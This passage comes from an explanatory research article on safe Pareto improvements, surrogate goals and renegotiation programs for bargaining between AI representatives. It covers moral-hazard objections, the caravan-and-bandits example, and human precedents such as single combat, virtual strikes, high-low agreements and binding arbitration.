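| Chicken | −9, −9 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Fearon's war with even odds | 40, 40 | 0, 0 | 40, 40 |

The theorem rules out only conflict that both sides like less than complete surrender. Macé and colleagues give the example of mutually assured destruction, which the parties would avoid if each would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated. In many strikes, lawsuits and ordinary wars, at least one side prefers the conflict to complete surrender. In Fearon's example, war is worth 40 to each state and handing over the entire prize is worth 0. Both states already get more than the minimum by fighting, so the theorem does not rule out the war, though they may still renegotiate if their sets happen to overlap.

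### Why renegotiation guarantees no more

From (0, 0), both countries would gain by moving to an equal split. But (0, 0) is the best point from which each country can still reach its favourite outcome without taking anything from the other. If Bobbesia gained anything more, a later move to (100, 0) would take that gain away.

A country that still hopes for its favourite outcome has a reason not to offer more. Suppose Aliceland also accepts an equal split. If Bobbesia would have settled for (100, 0), it now has a reason to withdraw that outcome from its set and take 50 instead, so the assumption that the opponent won't withdraw outcomes is no longer believable. Bobbesia can't gain this way from the smaller additions, because none of them gives it more than 0 unless it would have had more anyway.

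Repeated renegotiation doesn't remove the problem, even if the players must make some progress in every round. Suppose Aliceland is almost sure that by the tenth round Bobbesia will accept a split of 99 to 1. Its best plan is to concede no more than 1 in total, perhaps in ten steps of 0.1. If Bobbesia has the mirror-image belief, it does the same. Both countries gain a little in every round, and they finish at about (1, 1), although they could have had 50 each. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of rounds and any margin, however small, there are beliefs that leave both players within that margin of the minimum. Renegotiation therefore can't guarantee a better outcome, though players with less optimistic beliefs may do much better.

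### How far can the assumptions bend?

The theorem assumes that the players commit simultaneously and independently, so neither expects its own choice to influence the other's or treats it as evidence of what the other will choose. AI systems may not meet these conditions. One might announce its commitment first to sway the other, and a system's willingness to renegotiate might reveal something about how much it fears conflict. DiGiovanni also raises the more speculative possibility that an advanced AI could respond to the beliefs or decision theory behind a commitment as well as to the commitment itself.

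DiGiovanni reports unpublished work in which the core argument doesn't seem to require players to move simultaneously, but says this needs to be checked more precisely. Macé and colleagues say the sequential version requires stronger assumptions about beliefs. In that version, each player uses the program it would have used if the other had been unwilling to renegotiate, and renegotiates only with players that do the same. The next section examines this condition.

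When programs can be read in detail, there is a good argument that refusers won't bargain harder. If A offers a fallback only to opponents that don't make higher demands of SPI users, an opponent that raises its demands loses the fallback. The argument is weaker if opponents rely on crude signals. DiGiovanni notes that a party may avoid using detailed information about others, for fear that they will exploit its responses. It might then check only whether a counterpart uses SPIs at all, and treat SPI use as a sign of softness.

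A party that isn't certain whether counterparts will punish the clause can still gain on average by adding it. Suppose it expects the clause to save it 50 in one negotiation out of ten, and expects one counterpart in five to punish the clause by extracting an extra 10. It gains 5 and loses 2 on average, so it should add the clause. If the clause would save the 50 only once in a hundred negotiations, the average gain falls to 0.5, which is less than the loss, so the party should leave it out. Uncertainty about punishment therefore matters least where the conflict to be avoided is likely or very damaging.

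Each player must also be able to verify precisely what the other's program would have done in situations that never arise. A needs to know that B would have demanded 80% even if A had refused to renegotiate. With short programs, A can check this by reading the code. For systems whose behaviour is harder to predict, DiGiovanni suggests that a surrogate goal might be enough. A party could give its AI this goal and let it do all the bargaining, so that others would have to verify only the change of goal. Whether this works is an open question.

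The theorem also assumes that each player knows the other's payoffs, so it leaves out private information, which Fearon considers a main cause of war. Macé and colleagues expect that it would be straightforward to extend the theorem with commitments to disclose private information if the other side does something in return.

The construction behind the main theorem also has a flaw. DiGiovanni credits Lukas Finnveden with noticing that the program, Algorithm 2 in the paper, offers its fallback to any opponent that uses the same general kind of program, however aggressively that opponent renegotiates. Suppose Bobbesia would have accepted an equal split in the Costly War game because holding out for 90 risked a war and a payoff of −50. If Aliceland's program always adds the fallback, the worst Bobbesia can get by holding out is 0. Bobbesia may therefore hold out, and Aliceland, which would have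 received 50, may end up with 0. The theorem assumes that this kind of response won't occur, but the program itself gives Bobbesia a reason for it.

The proposed repair makes the offer conditional. Aliceland's program would check what Bobbesia's program would have accepted without the fallback, and would add the fallback only if Bobbesia's program withdraws nothing in response. Holding out would then again risk a war. DiGiovanni thinks the repair looks straightforward, but lists confirming it formally as future work. Until then, the proof that self-interested players will secure the Pareto meet minimum is incomplete, though the argument is plausible. The earlier result, that each player weakly prefers some renegotiation program to its original program, doesn't use Algorithm 2, but it doesn't guarantee that the two sides' proposals will match.

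### Better than the default, but better than the alternatives?

A party that compares an SPI only with its default may overlook a third option. In the symmetric equilibrium of the Demand Game, the SPI raises each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. But Aliceland could also bind its commission to demand the desert with an army no matter what. If Aliceland expects Bobbesia's commission to see this and back down, its expected payoff is 2. The proof that the SPI beats the default does not compare the SPI with this plan.

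Oesterheld has pointed out this gap in the justification for SPIs. In the notation used earlier, an SPI does not ensure that **u**(Π(Γ<sup>s</sup>)) ≥ **u**(Π(Γ\*)) for every other game Γ\* that the principals could have given their representatives. The gap would remain even if everyone were sure to cooperate, so it is separate from the worry that others will refuse or exploit an SPI.

Renegotiation programs can close this gap, because a party can add a renegotiation clause to any program. If Aliceland decides that its best plan is to bind itself to demand the desert, it can submit that commitment with a clause that proposes something less harmful than war if Bobbesia has made the same commitment. As long as Bobbesia doesn't punish Aliceland for including the clause, the commitment with the clause is at least as good for Aliceland as the commitment alone. The same is true of any other plan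 Aliceland might prefer.

Oesterheld has also discussed having the party adopt a surrogate goal first and decide on other bargaining commitments only afterwards, when it already cares about the surrogate goal. DiGiovanni infers that timing could be critical, since surrogate goals may work only if the party adopts them before making any other commitment.

Both approaches assume that the party would choose the same plan with or without the clause. In the Scheduling Game, "always slot 1" was better for player 1 than giving way only if the other side was more than one third likely to yield. With slot 3 as an assured fallback, player 1 gets at least 1 by insisting, which is the most it could have got by giving way.

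## Does a milder form of conflict encourage harder bargaining?

Player 1's reasoning in the Scheduling Game is an example of moral hazard, the tendency of people with insurance to take more risks. An SPI is rather like insurance against failed bargaining. If incompatible demands no longer lead to war, a party has less reason to keep its demands modest or to give in to a threat, and more reason to pick an aggressive representative.

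The objection that milder conflict encourages harder bargaining is serious because an SPI improves on the default only if the parties go on bargaining as they would have by default. If they bargain harder because they know an SPI is available, some may end up worse off than if nobody had thought of SPIs. Oesterheld and Conitzer's two assumptions do not rule this out, because they concern how a given representative plays. A principal who knows that the representatives will play the milder game can still choose a different representative.

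In the Demand Game, for example, a parliament that knows a clash is harmless when both sides are unarmed could gain by appointing commissioners who never back down. If both parliaments do this, every dispute ends in a clash, and the artificial penalty no longer protects a country that would have won the desert by default.

### The caravan and the bandits

The researcher Vojtěch Kovařík worked through the objection in a game between a merchant, who sends a caravan through a forest, and the leader of a group of bandits. The caravan's profit is worth 10, and food costs each side 1. Bandits who leave the caravan alone can forage, so they spend nothing on food and get 0, while the merchant gets 9. If armed bandits ambush the caravan and it gives in, the commotion ruins goods worth 2. The two sides split the remaining 8 evenly, which leaves each with 3 after buying food. If the caravan resists,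 the fight destroys all the goods and injures both sides, and each gets −2.

In one equilibrium of this game, the bandits ambush and the caravan gives in. In others, the caravan would resist with probability at least 3/5, so the bandits gain no more from an ambush than from foraging, and they stay away. Kovařík takes the first equilibrium as the default, so both sides get a payoff of 3.

Now suppose the bandits can come unarmed, and the caravan has agreed to respond to an unarmed demand exactly as it would to an armed one. If it gives in, no goods are ruined and each side gets 4. If it resists, it keeps everything and gets 9, while the bandits go home with nothing, still have to eat, and get −1. The payoffs are as follows, the merchant's first:

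| | Bandits come armed | Bandits come unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Caravan gives in** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Caravan resists** | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

Whatever the caravan does, both sides are better off if the bandits come unarmed, so the arrangement is an SPI. The bandit leader has a reason to adopt it because it raises the leader's payoff from 3 to 4 or from −2 to −1, depending on the caravan's choice.

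The merchant, however, also decides what to tell the caravan. Against armed bandits, the merchant gets 3 if the caravan gives in and −2 if it resists, so the merchant should tell it to give in. Against unarmed bandits, the merchant gets 4 if the caravan gives in and 9 if it resists, so a merchant who expects the bandits to use the SPI will tell it to resist. In the only equilibrium, the bandits come unarmed and the caravan resists, which gives the merchant 9 and the bandits −1.

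Nobody gets hurt, and the total payoff rises from 6 to 8. But the bandits' payoff falls from 3 to −1, so the result is not a Pareto improvement on the default. Kovařík suggests that a side payment might make up for such a loss, though he leaves the details open. Here, any payment between 4 and 6 from the merchant to the bandits would leave both at least as well off as under the default. To work out this range, however, they have to agree that each would have got 3 by default, and SPIs are meant to make such agreement unnecessary.

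### What happens in other settings

The table leaves out the option of walking away. Suppose the bandits can disband and become farmers, which is worth 1 to them. They prefer this to −1, so they leave, and the merchant keeps 9. This result seems good only because the merchant is better off without bandits.

Kovařík therefore replaces them with rangers, who keep the forest clear of monsters in return for a share of the caravan's profit. If the rangers leave, a merchant who still sends a caravan gets −1, and one who stays at home gets 0. Without the SPI, there is an equilibrium in which the merchant pays and both sides get 3. With the SPI, the rangers do better to make milder threats, the merchant then does better to refuse them, and the rangers then do better to leave. In the only remaining equilibrium, both sides give up the route. The merchant gets 0 and the rangers get 1, so both are worse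 off than before the SPI became available.

Repetition can help. If the same merchant and bandits meet indefinitely and care about their average payoffs, then in one possible equilibrium the bandits come unarmed, the caravan gives in, and both sides get 4 each time. The bandits can deter resistance by threatening to bring weapons to every later meeting, which would reduce the merchant's average to 3. But repeated games have many equilibria, so the two sides may not reach this one.

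If the merchant can see the bandits' commitment, they will commit to coming armed. The merchant will then tell the caravan to give in, and the bandits will get 3 instead of −1. Both sides miss the chance to get 4. Even if they can't commit, the bandits may come armed because the merchant might learn their plan. If the merchant has a probability *t* of learning that they will come unarmed, and otherwise expects weapons, coming unarmed is worth 4 − 5*t* to the bandits, which is less than 3 whenever *t* is above 1/5.

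### Acting as if the agreement did not exist

Kovařík concludes that SPIs work fully as intended only if, outside the situation that the SPI covers, principals and representatives also act as if SPIs did not exist. He imagines that a fairy whom nobody had heard of appears after the principals have sent out their representatives and can no longer influence them. The fairy offers a contract that replaces some bad outcomes with better ones. The principals can safely sign, because nobody could have prepared for the offer. If the principals had expected the fairy, they might have sent different representatives.

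He claims only that SPIs may work less well than the theory suggests when this condition fails, not that they are useless. But a breach can be very hard to detect. A principal might tell an AI representative to make itself more aggressive and leave no trace of the change. Another might adopt SPIs in good faith and years later, perhaps without noticing, start to favour representatives that bargain harder because hard bargaining no longer leads to disaster.

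The condition can fail even if no principal ever changes its mind. Kovařík imagines many merchants and groups of bandits who meet in random pairs. Each has a fixed strategy, and strategies that earn more become more common. Coming unarmed earns the bandits more than coming armed, so it spreads. If a share *s* of the bandits come unarmed, a caravan that always resists gets 11*s* − 2 on average, and one that always gives in gets 3 + *s*. Resisting therefore does better once more than half of the bandits are unarmed, and merchants whose caravans resist begin to displace the rest. Kovařík expects something similar among firms and people whose AI agents bargain for them repeatedly. A firm that refuses to make its agents more aggressive may lose out to competitors that make theirs so.

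Another researcher replied that the merchant could make a stronger commitment. The merchant would work out how the caravan should respond if all bandits were armed, and have it respond to unarmed bandits the same way. Since giving in is best against armed bandits, the caravan would give in to unarmed bandits too, and both sides would get 4. Bandits should come unarmed only to merchants who have made this commitment. A merchant with a reputation for keeping it would face unarmed bandits while competitors faced armed ones, so competition could favour such merchants.

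Kovařík agreed that this would work, but he didn't see how anyone could make such a commitment. Once unarmed demands are common, a world without them may be so different that nobody can say what the merchant would have done in it. He thought the commitment would be more realistic for an AI system far more powerful than its rivals.

### Lawyers with a fixed contract

Oesterheld replied that he knew of the condition and did not find it especially unrealistic. He accepted that it could fail over long periods. If he plans to have an AI manage his resources in 20 years, and until then trains his AI systems differently because he knows they will have surrogate goals, the arrangement may no longer be safe. But he described cases that avoid this problem. An agent that changes its own goals immediately will make all its later decisions with the new goals. An SPI may also cover a single isolated dispute.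 If the representative makes all the relevant decisions, only the representative has to act as it would in a world without SPIs.

In his main example, two parties each send a lawyer to settle a dispute. The parties sign a contract to pay the lawyers only in proportion to the payoffs of the altered game. In the Demand Game, each country might pay its lawyer $10,000 plus $1,000 for every point in the table of artificial payoffs. A lawyer who wins the desert would then earn $12,000, and one whose demand clashes with the other side's would earn $7,000, even though the clash does the country no harm.

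The contract can work even if the lawyers know exactly why it is written this way. A client may beg a lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer would lose money by obeying when giving in pays better. The ban on other payments matters because a client could otherwise promise to reimburse the lawyer for the $3,000 that a clash costs.

The contract doesn't control which lawyer each client hires. Oesterheld conceded that a client who needs a lawyer only for this dispute, and who knows how aggressive the candidates are, might be inclined to hire a more aggressive one because of the SPI. But he added that clients may just hire their usual lawyer, and he doubted that they could easily tell how aggressive different lawyers are. Kovařík suspected that people are better at judging this than they realise. He said clients might already choose aggressive lawyers because the legal system has made disputes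 less destructive. He thought the example was most likely to work for one-off events, which give selection less time to act.

The harm an aggressive lawyer does depends on whether both sides have accepted the SPI. If they have, a clash between two lawyers who always demand the desert is harmless. If the other side has not accepted it and also demands the desert, the result is war. Harder bargaining is therefore most dangerous when one side relies on an SPI that the other turns out not to accept.

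### Two ways to compare demands

A party considering an SPI will want some assurance that its counterpart won't demand more as a result. DiGiovanni has proposed two conditions that could provide this assurance. Each compares the counterpart's demands with a different baseline.

**Participation independence.** A party's demands are the same as if its counterpart had declined the SPI.

**Foreknowledge independence.** A party's demands are the same as if it had known, before setting them, that its counterpart would decline the SPI.

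Let **f** be the SPI, *p*<sub>i</sub> the program to which party *i* applies the SPI, and *d* the demands a program makes. Both conditions require *d*(**f**(**p**)<sub>i</sub>) = *d*(*p*<sub>i</sub>), meaning that the SPI itself leaves the demands unchanged. Participation independence also requires *p*<sub>i</sub> to be the program party *i* would have chosen if the others had used their original programs. Foreknowledge independence requires *p*<sub>i</sub> to be the program party *i* would have chosen if it had *believed* the others would use their original programs. DiGiovanni calls these working definitions and is not confident that they will hold up on further thought.

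DiGiovanni separates the two conditions with a party that demands 60% of a prize whether or not its counterpart participates, but would have demanded 50% if it had known that the counterpart would decline. The AI systems from the earlier coin-toss example, where each side expects 30 from a fight and 50 from a coin toss, can show why a party might behave this way. Suppose system A thinks B is equally likely to be stubborn, accepting no less than 50, or flexible, accepting anything from 40 up. A's expected payoffs are:

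| | A demands 50 | A demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **Clash leads to a fight** | 50 | 45 |
| **Clash leads to a coin toss** | 50 | 55 |

A demands 50 if it knows that B won't accept the coin toss, and 60 if it expects B to accept. When A has to choose before it learns B's decision, it demands 60 even if B declines. In that case, A's demands satisfy participation independence but not foreknowledge independence.

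Participation independence gives B a reason to join. Since A will demand 60 whether or not B joins, a stubborn B gets 50 by accepting the coin toss and 30 by refusing it, while a flexible B settles for 40 in either case. The condition therefore matters for DiGiovanni and colleagues' result that self-interested players will prefer to renegotiate. It holds automatically in their model because the players choose their programs independently.

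But a flexible B would have received 50 if the coin toss had never been possible, because A would then have demanded only 50. B can't recover the other 10 by refusing the coin toss, since A makes the same demand whether or not B joins.

The bandits are in the same position. When both sides choose independently, the merchant tells the caravan to resist whether or not the bandits come armed, which satisfies participation independence. The bandits get −1 by joining the SPI instead of −2, but this is still worse than their original 3. The merchant violates foreknowledge independence, since a merchant who knew the bandits would come armed would tell the caravan to give in. If the bandits instead commit visibly before the merchant chooses, the merchant gives in to armed bandits and resists unarmed ones. This violates participation independence too, and the bandits refuse the SPI.

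The case for foreknowledge independence is less settled. DiGiovanni says the precise argument for it is unclear, although some researchers consider it important. Its main attraction is that if a developer gives its AI an SPI and the AI's demands stay as they would have been without one, the SPI can't make conflict more likely with counterparts who decline it.

Without that protection, an SPI could cause fights that would not otherwise happen. Suppose A thinks there is a 90% chance that B will accept the coin toss, whether B is stubborn or flexible. Demanding 60 is then worth 54 on average, so A demands 60. If A's estimates are right, B is stubborn and declines the coin toss in one negotiation in 20, and the two sides fight. If coin tosses had not been possible, A would have demanded 50 and there would have been no fights. With these figures, A raises its demand only if it thinks B is more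 than 50% likely to accept the coin toss. The danger is therefore greatest when most parties use SPIs but some do not.

### Whether the surrogate goal or the demands should come first

The two conditions also affect when a party should adopt a surrogate goal. Suppose Bob plans to give his agent the goal of preventing Alice from burning money, but first decides how firmly the agent should resist threats. Since Alice burning money won't harm him, he tells the agent never to give in. If Alice then threatens to advertise instead, the agent won't give in to that threat either.

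If the agent adopts the surrogate goal first and then decides how firmly to resist, it has no more reason to refuse than it had before adopting it. In DiGiovanni's account, the order matters because whoever sets the demands would suffer from the surrogate threat only if the surrogate goal is already in place.

Participation independence alone does not require Bob to adopt the surrogate goal first. His instruction always to refuse satisfies it, provided he would have given the same instruction whether or not Alice went along with the surrogate goal. But the instruction violates foreknowledge independence if Bob would have told the agent to give in more often had he known that Alice would keep threatening to advertise. If counterparts insist on foreknowledge independence, Bob has a much stronger reason to adopt the surrogate goal before he makes any other bargaining commitment. Demands he set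 earlier could still qualify if he was not counting on a surrogate goal then, but he might find that hard to prove.

Getting the order right inside the agent may not be enough, because Bob himself never cares about burned money. If he chooses among several agents, or trains one over many years, he can favour those that resist more. DiGiovanni lists as an open question which bargaining decisions developers would have to leave to AI systems that already have surrogate goals. The more of these decisions a developer keeps for itself, the harder it will be to show that the prospect of milder conflict did not influence those decisions.

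## Which human practices come close?

People have long found ways to make their fights less destructive, and some of these resemble safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni cites two as historical precedents, single combat between champions and the Plains Indian custom of counting coup, but warns that both differ from SPIs in important ways. Labour disputes and lawsuits supply other candidates. Three questions show how close each one comes:

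- **Binding:** Do the parties commit themselves before they know the result?
- **Bargaining position:** Does each side keep the strength it would otherwise have had?
- **No loser:** Is every outcome at least as good for both sides as the one it replaces?

Two duellists who agree to stop at first blood both prefer a wound to death. But if the quicker one usually draws first blood and the stronger one usually wins a long fight, the agreement changes who is likely to win, and the stronger duellist may be worse off for agreeing.

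### Single combat and counting coup

In single combat, each army puts forward one or more champions, and both agree beforehand that the losing side will give up the prize. The Greek historian Herodotus describes a large contest of this kind from about 546 BC, when Sparta and Argos both claimed the borderland of Thyrea. They agreed that 300 men from each side would fight and that the winners' city would keep the land. The rest of both armies went home so that neither could step in if its men were losing.

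At nightfall only two Argives and one Spartan were still alive. The Argives assumed they had won and ran home with the news. The Spartan stayed, stripped the Argive dead of their armour and carried it back to his camp. The next day Argos claimed the land because more of its men had survived, and Sparta claimed it because its man had held the field. The argument turned into a full battle, which Sparta won after heavy losses on both sides.

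Neither city clearly broke its word, because they had not agreed on what would count as winning. But even a clear result would have been hard to enforce. The losing side would rather fight than give up the prize, as it would after a lottery held in place of a war, so only its oath or reputation would stop it.

A contest between equal numbers of champions also doesn't reflect the size of the armies behind them. A state with a four in five chance of winning a war would be foolish to accept an even contest. If the champions' odds match the armies', the contest works like the weighted lottery described earlier, but the side that loses it might still have won the war.

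More than a century after the Battle of the Champions, Argos proposed a treaty clause that would have let either Argos or Sparta challenge the other to a repeat. According to Thucydides, the Spartans thought the idea foolish but accepted it because they wanted good relations with Argos. Argos then allied itself with Athens, and the treaty never took effect.

Counting coup is a weaker precedent. Among the peoples of the North American Plains, a warrior won honour by touching an enemy with his hand or a stick, and touching a live, armed enemy could bring more honour than killing one from a distance. As late as the Second World War, Joe Medicine Crow, a Crow soldier in the US Army, performed one of the deeds his people required of a war chief when he disarmed a German soldier in a hand-to-hand fight and spared his life.

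The German army had made no agreement, and the encounter settled nothing between the two sides. In wars between Plains peoples, too, a warrior's honour came from his own community, and the enemy did not owe him land or horses because of it. The custom may have made some fights less deadly by rewarding daring above killing, but it did not decide disputes, so a losing side had no result to abide by.

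### Strikes without a stoppage

A strike puts pressure on both sides, because the firm loses revenue and the workers lose pay. It also harms customers, who have no part in the dispute. In 1949 LeRoy Marceau and Richard Musgrave proposed a way to keep the pressure without stopping work in essential industries. Employees would keep working, but the firm would have to pay out enough that it earned no more than during a strike, and the workers would receive so little that they felt the same pressure as strikers. Later writers called this a non-stoppage or virtual strike.

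Suppose a strike would cost a firm $50,000 a day in profit and its workers $30,000 a day in pay. If everyone keeps working and each side gives up the amount it would have lost, customers still get their goods and $80,000 a day is left over. In this pure form, the firm is no better off than in a real strike, and the workers are slightly worse off because they work for nothing instead of staying at home. They would need to keep a little of their pay to come out even. The benefit goes to the customers and to whoever receives the $80,000.

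Handing the money back would help the parties, but it would also give them less reason to settle. If each side got back $10,000 a day, holding out would cost the workers a third less and the firm a fifth less. The dispute could last longer, and the workers' ability to hold out would increase more than the firm's. For the same reason, players of a token game can't simply keep their surplus.

The early proposals differ over where the money should go:

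- Musgrave, the Yale economist Neil Chamberlain and David McCalmont wanted to spend it on public services or other government needs.
- Marceau wanted to return it to the parties as retroactive payments, in the hope that this would persuade them to accept the scheme. But parties who know they will get their money back are under little pressure.
- George Goble proposed in 1950 to refund everything if the parties settled within 90 days. If they did not, another 90 days would begin with the same deductions.

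Goble and Chamberlain also differ over how much each side should give up. Goble would have taken a quarter of the workers' and the managers' income, plus the firm's net profit. Chamberlain would have taken half of the workers' income and, from the firm, all of its net profit plus a sum equal to half of its fixed costs. He included the profit because a firm that keeps operating keeps its customers, and the workers get no matching advantage.

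The pressure of a real strike is hard to copy with any such formula. An employer may fear losing customers for good more than losing a few weeks' profit. If it has to surrender all its profit anyway, it has little reason to control costs, and it can cut prices to win new customers at no expense to itself. A real stoppage also inconveniences the public, who may press the employer to settle, whereas few passengers will complain to a bus company while its buses still run. The union also loses the shared cause that a stoppage gives its workers.

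### Two American attempts

Bus drivers and their employer in Miami tried a version of this in October 1960. After three days of an ordinary strike, they agreed to run the city's buses for free. The drivers worked without wages, and the Miami Transit Company paid for fuel and maintenance. The forgone money went to the passengers as saved fares. The arrangement lasted three days. The company's president then said his investigators had caught some drivers accepting tips, and the ordinary strike resumed.

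The tips mattered because the scheme depended on both sides actually giving up income. Unlike drivers on a picket line, drivers of free buses can collect tips, and grateful passengers may be generous.

The Dunbar Furniture Corporation of Berne, Indiana, and its local upholsterers' union wrote a more careful agreement in May 1964. If the union called a strike or the company announced a lockout, work would continue under the old contract for up to twelve weeks. A bank would hold half of every employee's earnings in a trust fund, and the company would pay in an equal amount. When the parties settled, they would get back a share that shrank with time. For an employee who earned $100 a week, the schedule works out as follows:

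| When the parties settle | Paid into the fund | Refunded | Lost | Pay lost in an ordinary strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of week 6 | $300 | $300 | $0 | $600 |
| End of week 9 | $450 | $337.50 | $112.50 | $900 |
| End of week 11 | $550 | $275 | $275 | $1,100 |
| End of week 12 | $600 | $150 | $450 | $1,200 |
| No settlement by then | $600 | $0 | $600 | $1,200 |

The agreement was binding in a way the Thyrea contest was not, because the parties signed it before any dispute arose, a third party held the money, and an arbitrator would rule on alleged breaches. It also barred outside help that would have relieved the pressure. The union could not support its members from its own funds, the company could not accept contributions from anyone, and a party that broke these rules owed the fund double what it had received.

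The agreement did not preserve the parties' bargaining positions, however. For the first six weeks, holding out caused neither side a lasting loss. The company also matched its employees dollar for dollar, regardless of how much a stoppage would have cost it. If a stoppage would have cost the company $300 a week for every $100 it cost a worker, the agreement replaced a three-to-one advantage for the union with equal losses.

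The arrangement also could have left both sides worse off. If they hadn't settled after twelve weeks, either side could still start an ordinary strike or lockout, and the fund kept the deductions. The parties would then have lost that money on top of their losses from the stoppage. A true safe Pareto improvement would have needed some way to prevent a strike or lockout after the twelve weeks.

The company and the union later renegotiated their contract without using the procedure. The prospect of the deductions may have helped them agree, but one peaceful renegotiation is weak evidence of that, since most contract talks end without a strike.

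### Virtual strikes in Italy

Italian unions have used the idea more often. Nicita (2009), in *Sciopero virtuale e (grado di) cooperazione reale*, lists six virtual strikes between 1989 and 2002. Airline pilots held the first, followed by police officers, doctors, the crews of the airline Meridiana, urban transport workers and helicopter crews. Nicita also counts four general agreements that regulate such strikes, including those for the administrative staff of Bocconi University and for rescue helicopter crews. In the usual Italian form, workers give all or half of their pay to a special fund, and the employer adds an equal amount.

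Nicita calls the six strikes successful but does not report how much either side gave up or what the unions won, so the strikes show that the practice is workable but not that it settles disputes well. The police case is also an odd fit because Italian law forbids the state police to strike. Their virtual strike therefore added a form of protest instead of replacing a stoppage they could lawfully have held.

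Outsiders may also find it hard to tell how many people are taking part. When pilots at Blue Panorama Airlines held a virtual strike in September 2012, the company played down its extent. VareseNews' *Sciopero Blue Panorama, i piloti rilanciano* (2012) reports the pilots' union's reply that all the staff had joined. In an ordinary strike, grounded aircraft would have helped settle the question.

A bill that the Italian cabinet approved in 2009 would have let the government require virtual strikes, defined as protests in which work continues, in certain occupations. Nicita objected that the bill specified what the workers would have to bear but not what the employer would. If the employer gives up nothing, the workers lose their pay while the firm keeps its revenue, which destroys the union's bargaining position instead of preserving it.

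Nicita's second objection comes from a model he developed with Matteo Rizzolli, in which an employer can't observe how hard people work. If output falls short, a strike harms both sides, and then they go back to cooperating. The prospect of this shared harm gives them a reason to cooperate, and a milder strike weakens that reason. If the law forces workers into virtual strikes, they may do the bare minimum, until the public suffers about as much from poor service as it would have from a stoppage.

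*The case for the virtual strike* (Nicita and Rizzolli, 2009) concludes that a well-designed virtual strike is always better for overall welfare than a standard one. This is a weaker claim than that the virtual strike is an SPI, because overall welfare can rise even if one party loses. The paper adds that virtual strikes would be most useful in the cases where workers have the least reason to choose them.

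*Virtual vs. Standard Strike*, by Innocenti and Nicita, compared the two kinds of strike in a laboratory experiment where participants played employers and workers. Participants went on strike more often when strikes were virtual, as predicted by the moral hazard objection that milder conflict leads to more of it. They also worked harder and earned more on average, so the extra strikes did not cancel out the benefit.

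The ranking changed when a standard strike also caused each side further harm. Strikes then became extremely rare, and effort and earnings rose above the levels reached with virtual strikes. The most destructive threat gave the best results because hardly anyone carried it out. Real disputes may not go so well, since a single strike in a hospital or a power station can do more damage than many years without strikes can offset. The experiment also tested only a weak version of the virtual strike, in which the workers bore a private cost and the employers did not. It therefore provides little evidence about schemes like Dunbar's, where both sides pay.

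### High-low agreements

In a high-low agreement, the two sides of a lawsuit set a minimum and a maximum payment before the verdict. The defendant pays the minimum if the jury awards less, the maximum if it awards more, and the award itself if it falls in between. The contract is binding. Because the trial still goes ahead, the side with the stronger case keeps most of its advantage.

Suppose a jury is equally likely to award a plaintiff $1,000,000 or nothing, and the parties sign a contract to keep the payment between $250,000 and $750,000. If the jury awards nothing, the contract makes the plaintiff $250,000 better off and the defendant $250,000 worse off. If it awards $1,000,000, the contract does the reverse. Whenever the contract changes the payment, one side loses exactly what the other gains, so no verdict can leave both better off than they would have been without it.

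The parties may still want the contract before the verdict because it reduces their risk. The average payment is $500,000 with or without the contract, but the contract halves the gap between the possible payments. Economists often represent caution by assuming that a person values money by its square root. Such a plaintiff would value the trial alone as much as a guaranteed $250,000, and the trial with the contract as much as a guaranteed $467,000. A defendant has a similar reason to sign if a million-dollar verdict would bankrupt them.

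This benefit depends on what the parties expect. If the same plaintiff is 80% sure of winning, the trial alone is worth $640,000 to the plaintiff and the trial with the contract only about $629,000, so the plaintiff will refuse the contract. The SPI in the Demand Game, by contrast, appealed even to very confident parliaments.

A high-low agreement also doesn't remove the wasteful part of the dispute, since both sides still pay for the trial. Litigants would come closer to an SPI if they agreed to a shorter, cheaper trial that was certain to produce the same verdict. Both would then save on legal fees, whoever won. However, it would be hard to find a cheaper procedure that favoured neither side.

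### Arbitration in place of strikes

Some governments bar police officers, firefighters or other public employees from striking and give them binding arbitration instead. If the union and the employer can't agree on a contract, an arbitrator sets the terms. Both sides know this long before they bargain, so the arrangement is firmly binding.

But arbitrators commonly consider what similar workers earn elsewhere and what the employer can afford, which has little to do with who would have held out longer in a strike. Suppose a strike would have won a 6% raise for train drivers, who could bring a city to a halt, and 1% for office cleaners, whom the city could easily replace. If an arbitrator gives both groups 3% because neighbouring cities do, the drivers lose, and so does the city in its dispute with the cleaners. To preserve each side's bargaining position, the arbitrator would have to award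 whatever a strike would have produced. The parties usually disagree about what that is, which may be why they could not settle.

Arbitration can also change what the parties ask for. If a union demands 10%, the employer offers 2% and both think the arbitrator will split the difference, they can expect a 6% raise. If the employer offers nothing, it can expect to pay only 5%. Each side therefore has a reason to hold back concessions before the hearing. One remedy is to require the arbitrator to choose one side's final offer unchanged, so that an extreme offer is likely to lose. That may bring the offers closer together, but the result still depends on what raise the arbitrator considers reasonable.

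The table applies the three questions to each practice:

| Practice | Binding in advance? | Keeps bargaining positions? | No loser in any outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single combat | By oath or reputation only | Only if the champions' odds match the armies' | No |
| Counting coup | No agreement | Does not settle the dispute | Does not settle the dispute |
| Virtual strike with all losses copied | Yes, if signed beforehand | In principle, but hard to achieve | Yes, but the gain goes to outsiders |
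| Dunbar agreement | Yes | No | No |
| High-low agreement | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Binding arbitration | Yes | No | No |

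## Why do human institutions rarely use such commitments?

Kovařík, who worked out the example of the caravan and the bandits, thinks it is some evidence against SPIs that people don't seem to use them. People are partly transparent to one another, and contracts and financial incentives bind them to some extent, so if SPIs work for AI systems, they should already work at least a little for people. He would expect to find them where the stakes are high and the parties reason carefully, as in lawsuits, business deals and politics, but he reports seeing nothing like them.

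Kovařík also says he knows little about law or politics, and asks people who know more for examples. His claim is therefore an impression, not the result of surveying contracts, settlements or treaties. Many settlements are confidential, so outsiders could easily miss a clause that works like a safe Pareto improvement (SPI). People may also use SPIs without noticing. For example, two men who shout at each other instead of fighting seem to have replaced a worse conflict with a milder one, but they may just be afraid of the police. Kovařík finds such cases too confusing to learn much from.

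He puts the chance at 75%, which he calls a wild guess, that SPIs will "add up to normality", meaning that they restate informal methods people already use, with similar benefits and limits. Oesterheld replied that he wasn't sure what this claimed, and offered several readings. Kovařík answered each of them:

| Possible meaning | Kovařík's answer |
|---|---|
| People who learn about SPIs have no reason to bargain differently, because they already use them or something equivalent | Unsure, but he would bet on it for most situations |
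| SPIs never change the game-theoretic analysis of a situation | No |
| SPIs don't change the analysis of most situations | Less sure, but he wouldn't bet on it |
| SPIs are irrelevant to dealings between AI systems | No |
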